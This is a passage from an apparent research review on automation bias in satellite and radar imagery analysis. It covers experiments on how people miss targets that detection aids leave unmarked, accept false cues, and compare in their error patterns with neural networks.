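The second experiment added blue boxes, which the instructions described as the output of a machine learning algorithm that might not always be accurate. The aid was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images, depending on the group. In a third of its errors, the aid drew no box in an image that had a target. In another third, it drew a box in an image with no target, and in the rest it boxed the wrong letter and left a real target unmarked.

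All six groups with an aid did better overall than the people without one. Total accuracy rose from 87% with the worst aid to 97% with the best. But when a target was present and no box appeared, people with an aid were less likely to find it than people without one. Those with the 70% aid found 66% of such targets, compared with 67% for the 80% aid and 52% for the 90% aid. The last figure is based on only four images per person.

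Participants with an aid in this experiment found fewer of these targets than participants without one in the first experiment. The aided group should have done better, because its members held a qualification that Amazon Mechanical Turk, the recruitment site, gives to workers with a record of good results, and the first experiment did not require it.

Trust in the aid may not be the only reason analysts miss unmarked targets. Matzen and colleagues note that people often miss rare targets even without an aid, and an accurate aid makes targets rare among the images it leaves unmarked. In the second experiment, every participant saw 48 images without a box. Of these, 20 (42%) contained a target with the 50% aid, 8 (17%) with the 80% aid, and 2 (4%) with the 95% aid. In the first experiment, 60% of all images contained a target. No group searched images with equally few targets unaided, so the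 experiments can't establish how much of the drop in detection comes from rarity and how much from reliance on the boxes.

Rarity can't be the only reason people miss unmarked targets. In the third experiment, 587 people worked with aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the mix of errors. In one version, every error was an unmarked target. At 70% accuracy, this version had 36 unmarked targets, and more than 40% of the images without a box contained one. Participants still found only 48% of the unmarked targets.

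In the groups whose aid erred only by leaving targets unmarked, people took about as long when they overlooked a target as when they found it. Many of them apparently looked at the image rather than skipping it, and still answered that there was nothing there. An agency could therefore miss some targets even if it required analysts to keep every unmarked image open for a minimum time.

False cues seemed to keep people alert. At 90% accuracy, participants found 26% of the unmarked targets when false cues made up a third of the errors and 44% when they made up two thirds. The effect of the mix of errors on finding unmarked targets fell just short of significance. If it is real, it adds a little to the case for a lenient threshold, because people who see the aid make mistakes are reminded that it can be wrong. When most of the errors were unmarked targets, people found significantly fewer of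 them with the 90% aid than with the 70% aid.

The last three experiments gave much lower figures than the second, probably partly because of who took part. The researchers had run short of workers with the special qualification and dropped the requirement. They also excluded anyone with a total accuracy below 60%. In the first experiment, that rule removed people who clicked at random. But when the aid is right at least 70% of the time, someone who answers "present" whenever a box appears will score at least 70% without checking anything, and will stay in the sample. The researchers excluded 21 of 58 people from the first experiment, but only about one in eight from each of the last three.

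The results for false cues also suggest that some people were not trying. To reject a false cue, they only had to look at the letter inside the box. In one group of the fourth experiment, people rejected false cues 33% of the time, compared with 97% for the qualified workers with an equally accurate aid. Matzen and colleagues call the lack of motivation a major limitation. The second experiment is probably the better guide to conscientious users. It suggests a loss of about 7 or 8 percentage points with a moderately accurate aid and perhaps 20 with a very accurate one.

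### What people believed about the aid

At the end of the second experiment, participants estimated how often the aid had been right. Enough people with the 50% aid overestimated it for the researchers to compare them with the rest of that group. When the aid was right, all of them did equally well, with 98.8% accuracy. When it was wrong, those who had overestimated it were right 67% of the time, compared with 85% for those who had judged it correctly and 78.5% for those who had underestimated it.

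These figures combine all three types of error, and people with this aid rejected nearly all the false cues. The overestimators must therefore have lost most of their points on targets outside the boxes. If they rejected 97% of the false cues, they were right about roughly half the images with a target that the aid had missed. By the same calculation, people with an accurate view of the aid were right about nearly 80% of them, a little above the unaided rate. (In some of these images, a person could also give the right answer by accepting a box on the wrong letter.)

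The comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, so it does not establish that agencies only need to tell analysts how often an aid fails. Cause and effect may also be reversed. Participants got no feedback, so they could learn about the aid's errors only by spotting them, and someone who overlooked most of the targets it missed would naturally think highly of it.

### Instructions and warnings

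The last two experiments tested whether different instructions could make people search more carefully. They used aids that were right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the images, with errors divided equally among the three types, as in the second experiment. The fourth had 303 participants and the fifth had 300.

In the fourth experiment, one group read that images with a target were the most important to get right, another read that images without a target were, and a third read that all images were equally important. In the fifth, one group read that they should look out for targets the aid had missed, another for false cues, and a third for any error by the aid.

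| Share of unmarked targets found | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images matter | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a target matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a target matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Look out for missed targets | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Look out for false cues | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Look out for all errors | 35% | 35% | 41% |

Telling people that targets mattered most made no significant difference to how many unmarked targets they found, and neither did an explicit warning about missed targets. People told that empty images mattered most found significantly more, but only compared with people told that all images mattered equally.

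Matzen and colleagues think that people told to care about targets concentrated on the images with boxes, because that was where the targets seemed to be. People told to care about empty images searched the images without boxes to make sure they were empty. Even when people in this group missed an unmarked target, they had spent longer on the image than the other two groups did, so the instruction did make them search more.

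A general warning about errors also had some effect. People who read it found more unmarked targets than people who had read only that all images mattered. Matzen and colleagues compare this with work by Kunar and Watson (2023) on software that marks possible cancers in mammograms. In that work, a warning that the marks might lead people to overlook a cancer had little effect. Participants made fewer mistakes on wrongly marked images only when the instructions told them not to use the marks at all, which defeats the purpose of having them.

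The most useful hint for an imagery agency is that the wording of the task affects how many unmarked targets analysts find. Analysts who have to certify that an unmarked image is empty have a reason to search it, while those who have to find targets will look where the aid has drawn boxes. But even the best group in the table found only about half of the unmarked targets, and nobody in these experiments had a professional reputation at stake.

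### More targets found in total, fewer of the unmarked ones

In the letter experiments, people overlooked more of the targets that the aid had missed, and yet no group with an aid had a lower total accuracy than the people without one. A short formula shows how both can be true. Let h be the aid's hit rate, a the chance that a person reports a target with a cue, and u the chance that the person finds a target without one. A share h of the targets has a cue and a share 1 − h does not, so:

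joint hit rate = h·a + (1 − h)·u

If the aid marks 90% of targets (h = 0.9), and analysts find 98% of the marked targets (a = 0.98) and half of the unmarked ones (u = 0.5), then analysts using the aid would find about 93% of all targets (0.882 + 0.05). These inputs are illustrative, though the experiments make them plausible. People without an aid found 74% of the letters.

Out of 100 targets, the aid marks 90, and the person reports about 88 of those. Alone, the person would have found about 67 of the same 90, so the cues add more than 21. Of the 10 unmarked targets, the person finds 5 with the aid, but would have found 7 or so alone. The aid is a great success overall, but anyone who looks only at the total will not notice the two or so unmarked targets lost.

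Setting the joint hit rate equal to the unaided rate, U, gives the hit rate at which the aid neither helps nor hurts:

break-even h = (U − u) ÷ (a − u)

With the same inputs, the break-even share is 0.24 ÷ 0.48, or 0.5. An aid raises the total number of hits if it marks more than half of the targets and lowers it if it marks fewer. If people never looked outside the boxes, u would be 0 and the break-even share would rise to about 0.76. The aid that marks 90% of the targets would still increase hits. The formula leaves out false reports, which could outweigh that gain.

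The break-even point depends heavily on how well people do without the aid. Suppose that an aid always makes people miss a third of the unmarked targets they would otherwise have found, and that they still report 98% of the marked ones. With the Florida volunteers' unaided rates, an aid would need to mark about 91% of the targets on open ground to break even, but only 38% among the pines. The figure is higher on open ground because the volunteers already found most of the targets there unaided, so an aid could add fewer detections and would make them miss more of the unmarked targets.

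Maltz and Shinar reported in 2003 that cues helped people find targets in complex scenes but made them worse at it in easy ones. The Florida results show a similar pattern. When boxes marked all three vehicles, volunteers located 82% of the launchers among the pines, up from 63%, but only 86% on open ground, down from 95%. The launcher was marked in all of these images, so the loss on open ground means that a, the chance of choosing a marked target, fell. The volunteers may have chosen one of the other marked vehicles instead. Differences between the images could also explain some of these changes.

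Using a single value of u for every aid is a simplification. In the letter experiments, people tended to find a smaller share of the unmarked targets as the aid improved, so u falls as h rises. Total accuracy still rises, but the person adds less to it. With an aid that was right on 50% of the images, people reached 87% accuracy, 37 points more than the aid alone. With the 95% aid, they reached 97%, 2 points more than the aid alone. An agency that keeps analysts to catch what the detector misses should expect them to catch a smaller share of those misses as the detector improves.

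This explanation applies to any kind of detector, because a missing box looks the same whether the software measures brightness or runs a neural network. As with neural networks, participants in the letter experiments could not tell from an image whether the aid was likely to miss its target, because the images were matched. With the older radar detector, an analyst who knew that it responded to bright spots could at least have searched harder for dim vehicles. When analysts cannot predict which targets the aid will miss, the only safe policy is to search everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to save.

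The formula also uses a single value of h, but a real detector may mark nearly all targets of one type and almost none of another. Suppose an adversary modifies its launchers and the network stops recognising them. For these launchers h is 0, and the joint hit rate is u. With the illustrative inputs, analysts would find 50% of them with the aid and 74% without it. If the modified launchers made up 2% of all targets, the overall hit rate with the aid would fall only from 90% to about 89%, and the drop could easily be attributed to bad weather.

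## Why analysts accept false cues

When the objects are simple, false cues are much easier to deal with than unmarked targets, because the analyst only has to decide what is inside the box. Qualified workers in the letter experiments rejected about 97% of false cues with one aid. But trained radar analysts in another experiment accepted about 40%, so an analyst who knows where to look can still misjudge what is there.

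### What it costs to reject a cue

Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model of how long a search takes:

search time = a + nT ÷ 2

In this formula, n is the number of objects that are not the target, T is the time needed to dismiss one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by 2 because people find the target, on average, after looking at half of the other objects. From their earlier experiment with toy-block objects in a room, Warden and colleagues put T at 0.33 seconds and a at 4.6 seconds. With 32 objects, the model gives about 10 seconds for an unaided search and about 5 seconds with a correct cue, close to the times they had measured.

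By the same model, a person can dismiss a wrong cue in a third of a second, but they then have to begin the search that the cue was supposed to replace. That search takes about five seconds more if the target is elsewhere in the room. If there is no target, they have to look at everything. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) gives the time for that as a + nT, or about 15 seconds here. Accepting the cue ends the job at once, so a hurried person has a reason to accept it even when it looks slightly wrong.

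The time limit did no harm in Kibbe and Weisgerber's ship-naming experiment, perhaps because participants who rejected the aid's suggestion had to think of another class but did not have to search for another ship.

An aid's record matters too, and it should. An analyst who can't quite make out an object has to combine what they see with how often the aid's cues are right:

odds that the object is a target = odds that a cue is right × fit of the view

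The fit is how likely the view would be if the object were a target, divided by how likely it would be if the object were something else. Suppose the aid cues a blurred shape as a launcher, but a truck is twice as likely to produce that shape. The fit is then one half. If 80% of the aid's cues are right, the odds that a cue is right are 4 to 1, and the fit halves those odds to 2 to 1 for this object. The analyst should accept the cue even though the shape looks more like a truck. If only 15% of the cues are right, as in the example with 1,000 tiles, the chance of a launcher is about 8%, and the analyst should reject the cue.

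Analysts who use a good aid sensibly will therefore accept some false cues. Accepting a false cue is a mistake when a look at the object would have shown that the cue was wrong, or when analysts trust the aid as much in a search where most cues are false as they did where targets were common.

### Arrows that point at the wrong object

In 1999 Wickens, Conejo and Gempler reported that pilots followed cues that pointed away from the true target. A pilot who does this chooses the wrong object and also leaves the real target unreported. An analyst can make the same two errors with a satellite image if the aid boxes a truck and leaves the launcher beside it unmarked.

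Later researchers asked whether some kinds of cue are harder to resist than others. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers looked for hostile targets with a cue that was 85% reliable. Some saw the likely location on a hand-held display, and others saw an arrow in a headset pointing towards it in the scene. The arrow helped soldiers more than the hand-held display when it was right, but hurt their performance more when it pointed at something that was not a target.

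Warden and colleagues then tested three kinds of cue with 56 people, who searched a room containing 48 objects. Before each trial, participants saw the object they had to find. They searched either unaided or with one of the cues shown in a headset: an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map of the room with the object highlighted, or a picture of the object that stayed in view. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other.

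People did better with the arrow or the map than with the picture, both overall and when the cue was right. When the cue was wrong, they did worse with the arrow or the map than with the picture, and people with the most effective cue were the most likely to follow it without looking carefully at the object. The aids also differed in how easily people could check them. With an arrow or a map, people had to compare the object with their memory of the target. The picture didn't show them where to look, but they could compare it directly with the object. A box on a satellite image is like the arrow because it shows the location, but the analyst has to remember what a launcher looks like.

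Following the arrow blindly was a reasonable strategy in this task. Someone who did so on every trial and made no other mistakes would have been wrong 17% of the time. In the earlier experiment by the same group, unaided searchers were wrong 18.8% of the time and took twice as long as those with an arrow. The comparison is rough because the rooms held different numbers of objects, but it suggests that people could get about the same accuracy in half the time by following the arrow.

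Warden found the same tendency to follow incorrect cues in three further experiments, which used a wide desktop display, a headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. Cues improved search in all three. The tendency was slightly stronger when two cues appeared together, one giving the target's general direction and the other its exact position. The same may happen to an analyst when a box and a list entry both label an object as a launcher. If both come from the same detector, the second adds no evidence that the first is right.

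None of the participants in these experiments were imagery analysts. They also knew that the object they were looking for was there, which gives people more reason to accept a cue than they would have in a search where most scenes are empty.

### Vehicles in optical, infrared and radar images

Analysts may have to identify an object as well as find it. Zelnio and Fendley built an aid for classifying objects in optical and radar images (*Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design*, 2018). It improved people's accuracy and confidence but did not make them faster. People trusted the aid more with optical images, but their aided answers were more accurate with radar images.

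That mismatch makes sense if people trust an aid more when they can see that it is right. In an optical image, a person can often recognise a truck and confirm the aid's answer. Radar images are harder to interpret by eye, so people need the aid more but have less basis for trusting it.

In another experiment, the same two researchers asked 30 people from a college community to classify three types of vehicle in optical, infrared and radar images, with five levels of support. Accuracy was 63.7% without support and reached 86.5% with it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so people without support could see something useful in the images but were far from certain.

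The participants also gave reasons for their answers, and said they had relied on the aid's suggestion for 54% of their wrong answers with optical images, 47% with infrared and 63% with radar. The high figure for radar fits the idea that people rely on an aid most when they can't read the image themselves. But infrared images are also unlike ordinary photographs, and their figure was the lowest, so unfamiliarity with the sensor can't be the whole explanation.

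These percentages do not measure harm. If an aid is right on 85 of 100 images, a person who always follows it makes 15 errors, all of them from following the aid. A person who ignores the aid and gets 64 images right makes 36 errors, none of them from following it. The first person has the higher percentage but makes fewer than half as many errors. To judge whether people relied on the aid too much, one would also need the aid's own accuracy and the share of correct answers for which people relied on it.

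The reasons people give for accepting a false cue are uncertain evidence of why they accepted it. Someone who has just named the wrong vehicle may mention the aid because it offers an excuse, or because its suggestion is easier to remember than the shape of a shadow. They may also have been about to give the same wrong answer before they saw the suggestion. Conversely, a suggestion can change how someone sees an ambiguous shape, and they may then sincerely report that they relied on the image.

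### Changing an answer after random disagreement

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking participants for an answer both before and after the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used this method in a simulation of drone warfare in which a machine gave random advice.

On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed on half of the trials, regardless of the correct answer, and nobody told the participants whether they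 or the robot had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people did the task with either a life-sized robot in the room or a projected one. In the second, 423 people did it online with one of three virtual robots.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
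| Final answers that were right after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is below the 50% that a coin toss would give. Random advice can have this effect because the participants were right more than half the time, so most of the robot's disagreements with them were mistakes. A person in the second experiment who gave way every time would have got about 35% correct.

It made little difference what the robot looked like or whether it was in the room or on a screen. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that spoke and gestured, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box, which is much closer to what an imagery analyst sees.

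People who changed their answers after the robot disagreed had been less sure of them to begin with. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged about 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept their answers. They were no more confident after changing. But when the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement carried no information. A box that happens to match an analyst's wrong first impression could mislead the analyst in the same way.

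Participants' ratings suggest that they changed their answers partly because they thought the robot was capable, not simply out of deference to authority. Those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. In the second experiment, people rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The robot's answers were random, and it disagreed with the first group on six of the 12 trials. A perfect machine would have disagreed on about three. Participants didn't know how often they were right, so they could hardly tell the robot from a perfect machine.

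Feedback might have helped the analysts. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people learned the true answer after each decision, such as whether a product was faulty. In such studies, people trusted accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Imagery analysts may wait months to learn whether a suspected launcher was real, and sometimes never find out.

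Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make participants feel that the stakes were grave, not to model how military analysts identify targets. The picture that reappeared contained no clue to its symbol, so participants had to rely on a fading memory, and looking harder could not help them. An analyst shown a false cue can still examine the image, and can often enlarge it or compare it with another.

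The experiment also can't show whether people would defer too much to a useful detector. If a person is right with probability p and a machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, then in a choice between two answers:

chance that the machine is right when they disagree = m(1 − p) ÷ [m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

If people are right 72% of the time on their own, a machine that answers at random is right in only 28% of disagreements, and people should ignore it. A machine that is right 90% of the time is right in about 78% of disagreements, and people should defer to it unless they have a particular reason for confidence. The same 58% rate of changed answers would be far too high with the first machine and probably too low with the second. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who are unsure readily defer to a machine of unknown quality, even when the simulated decision is whether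 to kill.

### Nuclear experts and cooling towers

If people accept false cues because they are uncertain, experts should accept fewer of them, at least when their expertise helps them recognise the object. Gastelum and colleagues tested this with photographs of real structures. Participants decided whether each photograph contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the broad tower with a narrowed waist that stands beside many power stations. The others showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. The novices were online workers, and the experts were a few nuclear fuel cycle specialists at Sandia. Both groups did the task with and without a mock aid that was right 80% of the time.

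Correct boxes helped novices more than anyone else. But when the aid boxed the wrong structure or missed a real cooling tower, novices were less accurate than they were without an aid. Even with a box marking where to look, some could not tell whether the tower inside it was the right kind. Gastelum and colleagues think these novices deferred to the aid because they were unsure.

The experts did no worse when the aid's output was wrong than when they had no aid, and they handled its false cues better than the towers it left unmarked. Someone who knows what a cooling tower looks like can reject a boxed smokestack as easily as people rejected the wrong letter in the letter experiments.

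The experts may not have been completely immune, however. They became more accurate when the aid correctly drew no box, which means that they treated the absence of a box as evidence that there was no tower. This should have made them somewhat less accurate when the aid missed a tower. Gastelum and colleagues call this part of their work a small case study, and in a small group a loss of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

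The protection that expertise gives also depends on how well the analyst knows the object. Gastelum and colleagues expect that safeguards inspectors will sometimes have to judge unfamiliar equipment and will then behave more like novices. The researchers recommend different aids for people with different levels of expertise. This may be hard to arrange for imagery analysts, because the same person can know one country's tanks thoroughly but have seen a new launcher only twice.

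### Trained analysts with radar images

*An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008) most closely matches the analysts' job. At the University of Haifa, the researchers recruited 25 people with a background in interpreting radar images. Some were serving soldiers and officers, and others were students in the reserves who had been military analysts. Five did so badly that the researchers judged their knowledge of radar targets to be superficial and excluded them, so the results describe only the 20 better analysts.

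Each analyst worked through 72 radar images of 10 to 18 vehicles each. The targets were a tank and two types of armoured troop carrier. The other vehicles were a bulldozer and the ZIL-131, the same model of truck that stood near the launcher in Florida. A mock aid drew red ellipses around 80% of the targets, and 20% of its ellipses were around other vehicles. The analysts were told to examine every vehicle, with or without an ellipse, and to mark the targets. They had no time limit and took the task seriously enough to compete over their scores.

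The analysts marked 84% of the targets that had an ellipse and about 40% of the other vehicles that had one. Setter and colleagues concluded that the analysts were interpreting the images and not just copying the aid. The figures support this conclusion, because a person who copied the aid would have marked 100% of both.

Checking the cues did not make the analysts more accurate overall. In every 100 ellipses, 80 surrounded a target and 20 surrounded something else. The analysts correctly rejected about 12 of the 20 false cues but wrongly rejected about 13 of the 80 correct ones. They judged about 79% of the vehicles with an ellipse correctly, and would have judged 80% correctly if they had accepted every cue. Checking might still be worthwhile where a false report does more damage than a missed target.

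The published averages also allow an estimate of how often the analysts marked vehicles that had no ellipse. Across all vehicles, they marked 79% of the targets and about 26.5% of the non-targets. If they marked 84% of the cued targets, they must have marked about 59% of the uncued ones. The figure for uncued non-targets depends on how many non-targets there were, and is about 23% if targets and non-targets were equally common.

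| | With an ellipse | Without an ellipse (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets marked | 84% | 59% |
| Other vehicles marked | 40% | 23% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.37 | +0.25 |

The main difference is in the criterion. The analysts needed less evidence to report a vehicle if it had an ellipse, which was reasonable when four out of five ellipses were right. Their sensitivity was modest with or without an ellipse, so they often could not tell a troop carrier from a truck or a bulldozer even when they knew exactly where to look.

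Nine analysts did a shorter version of the task while a device recorded their eye movements. They looked more often and for longer at the vehicles marked with an ellipse than at the others. This suggests that the analysts who accepted false cues in the main experiment probably did so after looking at the vehicles, whereas the usual account of automation bias is that people skip the check. Requiring analysts to inspect every cue would have changed little here. Setter and colleagues also gave the analysts a magnifier and, for half of the images, reference pictures of the vehicles, but the pictures did not reduce false reports.

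Matzen, Haass and colleagues, in *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, found striking differences between how professional radar analysts and novices search radar images. But search skill is of limited use against a false cue, because the aid has already marked the location. The analyst still has to recognise the object there, and radar images can make that difficult for anyone.

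A more reliable aid does not necessarily reduce false reports. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert radar analysts with aids of different reliability. With a more reliable aid, the analysts found more of the targets but also had a higher false alarm rate, probably because they required less evidence before accepting its cues.

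Accepting false cues would do more harm in a search where targets are rare. In the example with 1,000 tiles, analysts who accepted 84% of the 9 correct cues and 40% of the 50 false ones would report about 8 real targets and 20 false ones. The earlier estimate of two or three false reports was based on analysts accepting only 5% of false cues. That rate is realistic for objects as easy to recognise as letters, but not for small vehicles on radar.

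Analysts who knew that most cues were wrong would presumably be more cautious, but when sensitivity is low, caution also leads them to reject many correct cues. With a d' of 1.25, and the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal spread, analysts who accepted 10% of false cues instead of 40% would accept about 49% of correct ones instead of 84%. They would then report about five false targets and only four or five of the nine real targets that the aid had marked.

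## Whether analysts catch errors that people would not make

The trained radar analysts accepted about 40% of the false cues they saw, but every false cue surrounded a real vehicle, and a person can easily mistake a bulldozer for a troop carrier on radar. A neural network may also draw a box around an empty patch of scrub. Analysts ought to catch that mistake easily, since hardly anyone would report empty scrub as a tank.

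People tend to call errors like this strange, which conflates two properties. The error is opaque, meaning that nothing in the image explains it, and it occurs on an image that people find easy. Either property can occur without the other, as these invented cases show.

| | People usually judge the image correctly | People often judge the image wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **The analyst can see the cause** | A brightness detector boxes a bush and ignores a launcher in plain view | A brightness detector ignores a dim launcher among bright trees |
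| **The analyst cannot see the cause** | A network boxes bare scrub | A network labels one of two nearly identical trucks as a launcher |

The opacity of an aid matters most before the analyst looks at the image, because an analyst who knows why the aid fails can predict where it will fail next and search harder there. After that, how easy people find the image matters more, because it affects whether the analyst will notice the aid's mistake.

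Older aids could also make errors that people would not make, for reasons that analysts could not see. The detector in the Florida radar experiment responded only to bright spots, so it could rank a bush above a launcher that any volunteer would have spotted. An analyst who did not know how the detector worked would have seen some misplaced boxes without knowing why they were misplaced.

The rule "it boxes the brightest spots" is enough to predict most of the older detector's mistakes, but even the developers of a trained network can't give the analyst such a rule, because none exists for a set of learned weights. A network may also succeed on images that people get wrong, which makes its failures on easy ones more surprising. An analyst who has slowly learned the weak points of one version may have to start again after an update. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade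 of Vision-Language AI* (2026) gives an example from software that describes photographs. Older programs sometimes left out people they had correctly recognised, and newer ones rarely do.

### Where people fail and where detectors fail

Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, measured how well people search satellite images without an aid. They showed 417 online workers an example object, such as a helicopter, and asked them to mark every object of the same type in a larger scene. There were 500 scenes and 13 types of object, and most scenes held one or two targets. People found 68% of the targets, and 34% of their marks were wrong. In a second experiment with 200 of the scenes, people found 72% of the targets, and 27% of their marks were wrong.

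Target size had the biggest effect on whether people found a target. A statistical model of the first experiment predicted that people would find over 90% of targets that covered about 100 by 100 pixels, but less than 80% of those of the median size, about 66 by 66. In the second experiment, people could still find small targets if the image was clear. They missed more targets that differed in colour from the example, but colour had no significant effect on how difficult they thought a scene was, so they may not know when to be more careful.

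People missed only a slightly larger share of targets in scenes that had more of them. Wrong marks were most common in scenes with few targets. In the first experiment, 57% of the marks in scenes with a single target were wrong, perhaps because people assumed there must be more to find. Some of the wrong marks were due to vague instructions, since the workers had to decide for themselves whether a van was the same type of object as a car.

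When the target is better defined, people miss real objects more often than they mark false ones. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) asked 24 geoinformatics students to mark small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert. Precision was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than recall in every condition, so the students were cautious about marking panels. The six students who had worked on professional annotation projects, for an average of 22 months, did no better than the others.

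The researchers also combined the students into groups of three, which either voted on each panel or checked one another's work in turn. Groups made fewer false marks than individuals but did not find significantly more panels. If three people each find 80% of the panels and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote should find about 90%. The lack of a clear gain suggests the students tended to miss the same panels, although four voting groups may have been too few to detect a modest improvement. If people do tend to miss the same things, a second analyst may add less than an aid that misses different ones.

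A detector's failures depend more on how far an image departs from its training images than a person's do. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with networks trained on ordinary photographs. On similar photographs, both named about 96% of the objects correctly. On solid black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%.

In overhead imagery, the corresponding changes would be new terrain, snow or haze, a different sensor, or a slanting view that alters a vehicle's outline. Ratches warns that a detector's ROC curve holds only for one combination of scene and training images, which applies to all of these changes. An analyst who has seen trucks from many angles may cope with such a change better than a network that has seen them only from directly above. An agency can't estimate the size of any such advantage from the silhouette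 results, because silhouettes look nothing like satellite images.

### Measuring error overlap

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. Krebs, Scribner and colleagues (1999), in *Comparing human target detection with multidimensional matched filtering methods*, gave 14 military officers one second to decide whether an infrared scene contained a tiny aeroplane. They ran a matched filter, an older kind of detector built around the target's known shape, on the same scenes. The officers and the filter both did well with long-wave infrared and badly with short-wave infrared. Krebs and colleagues suggested using the filter to predict human performance, but they compared overall ROC curves, which don't show whether the officers and the filter made errors on the same scenes.

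Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure for this, which they call error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement is inevitable, because two observers who are nearly always right will nearly always agree. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, then:

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

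error consistency, κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce. A positive value means that the observers tend to fail on the same images, and a negative value means that they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose an analyst judges 80 of 100 images correctly and an aid judges 90 correctly, so that the expected agreement is 74%:

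| Images that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | −0.15 |
| 2 | 74% | 0 |
| 6 | 82% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.62 |

The last row shows the highest value possible here. The analyst makes twice as many errors as the aid, so at least ten of the analyst's errors must be on images that the aid gets right.

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 networks on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and networks agreed with one another even more. But on the line drawings and mixed pictures, people and networks agreed only about as often as chance would predict. Because the networks agreed so closely, an agency that uses a second detector to check the first may find that both fail on the same images.

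A gap in accuracy can make people and networks look less alike than they are. On the silhouettes, people were 75% accurate and networks 54%, so κ could not have exceeded 0.56 even if the networks had failed on every image that people got wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency in the 2020 results to large differences in accuracy.

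Later measurements are higher. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested newer models on heavily distorted images, gives values between 0.15 and 0.45. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-analysed earlier results and confirmed that people agree with one another more than models agree with people. Individual values are uncertain, though. In the re-analysis, the models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the data could not show which model was most like a person.

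In *More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes for which ten people's answers were already available. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 were less consistent, with a median of 78% of the human level. Accuracy was a poor guide to how closely a model's errors resembled people's, since in 37% of the possible pairs of models, the more accurate model's errors were less like people's.

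The claim that neural networks fail on different images than people do is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was in 2020, at least for silhouettes and the best general-purpose models. It may still hold for an agency's detector trained on satellite images, which none of these measurements covers. The people in the silhouette tests also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. An analyst with more time would make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones.

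The measure has two limitations in a search task. It scores each image only as right or wrong, so if an analyst overlooks a launcher and the aid boxes the wrong truck on the same image, they count as agreeing. It also compares the analyst and the aid working separately, but an analyst who would judge an image correctly alone may still accept a wrong box shown on the screen.

### When different errors help

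The share of targets that an analyst and an aid find together depends on two things the analyst does with unmarked images: whether they search them, and whether they see the target when they do. The earlier formula combined these in a single term, u. Separating them gives:

joint hit rate = h·a + (1 − h)·s·v

As before, h is the share of targets that the aid marks, and a is the chance that the analyst reports a marked one. The new term s is the share of unmarked targets whose images the analyst searches, and v is the chance of finding the target in a search. The value of v is low if the aid misses targets that people also miss, and high if it misses targets in images that people find easy.

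Suppose the aid marks 90% of the targets and the analyst reports 98% of those. The joint hit rate is then:

| | Analyst can find 95% of the targets the aid misses | Analyst can find 40% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Searches every unmarked image | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Searches half of them | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Searches none | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Both columns can describe an analyst with the same overall skill. Someone who finds 74% of all targets without an aid could find 95% of those the aid misses and 72% of the rest (κ = −0.14), or 40% of those the aid misses and 78% of the rest (κ = 0.22). With a full search, the first pattern, in which the analyst's errors are less like the aid's, raises the share of targets they find together by more than five percentage points over the second. The gain falls to less than three points if half the images go unsearched, and to zero if the analyst doesn't search at all.

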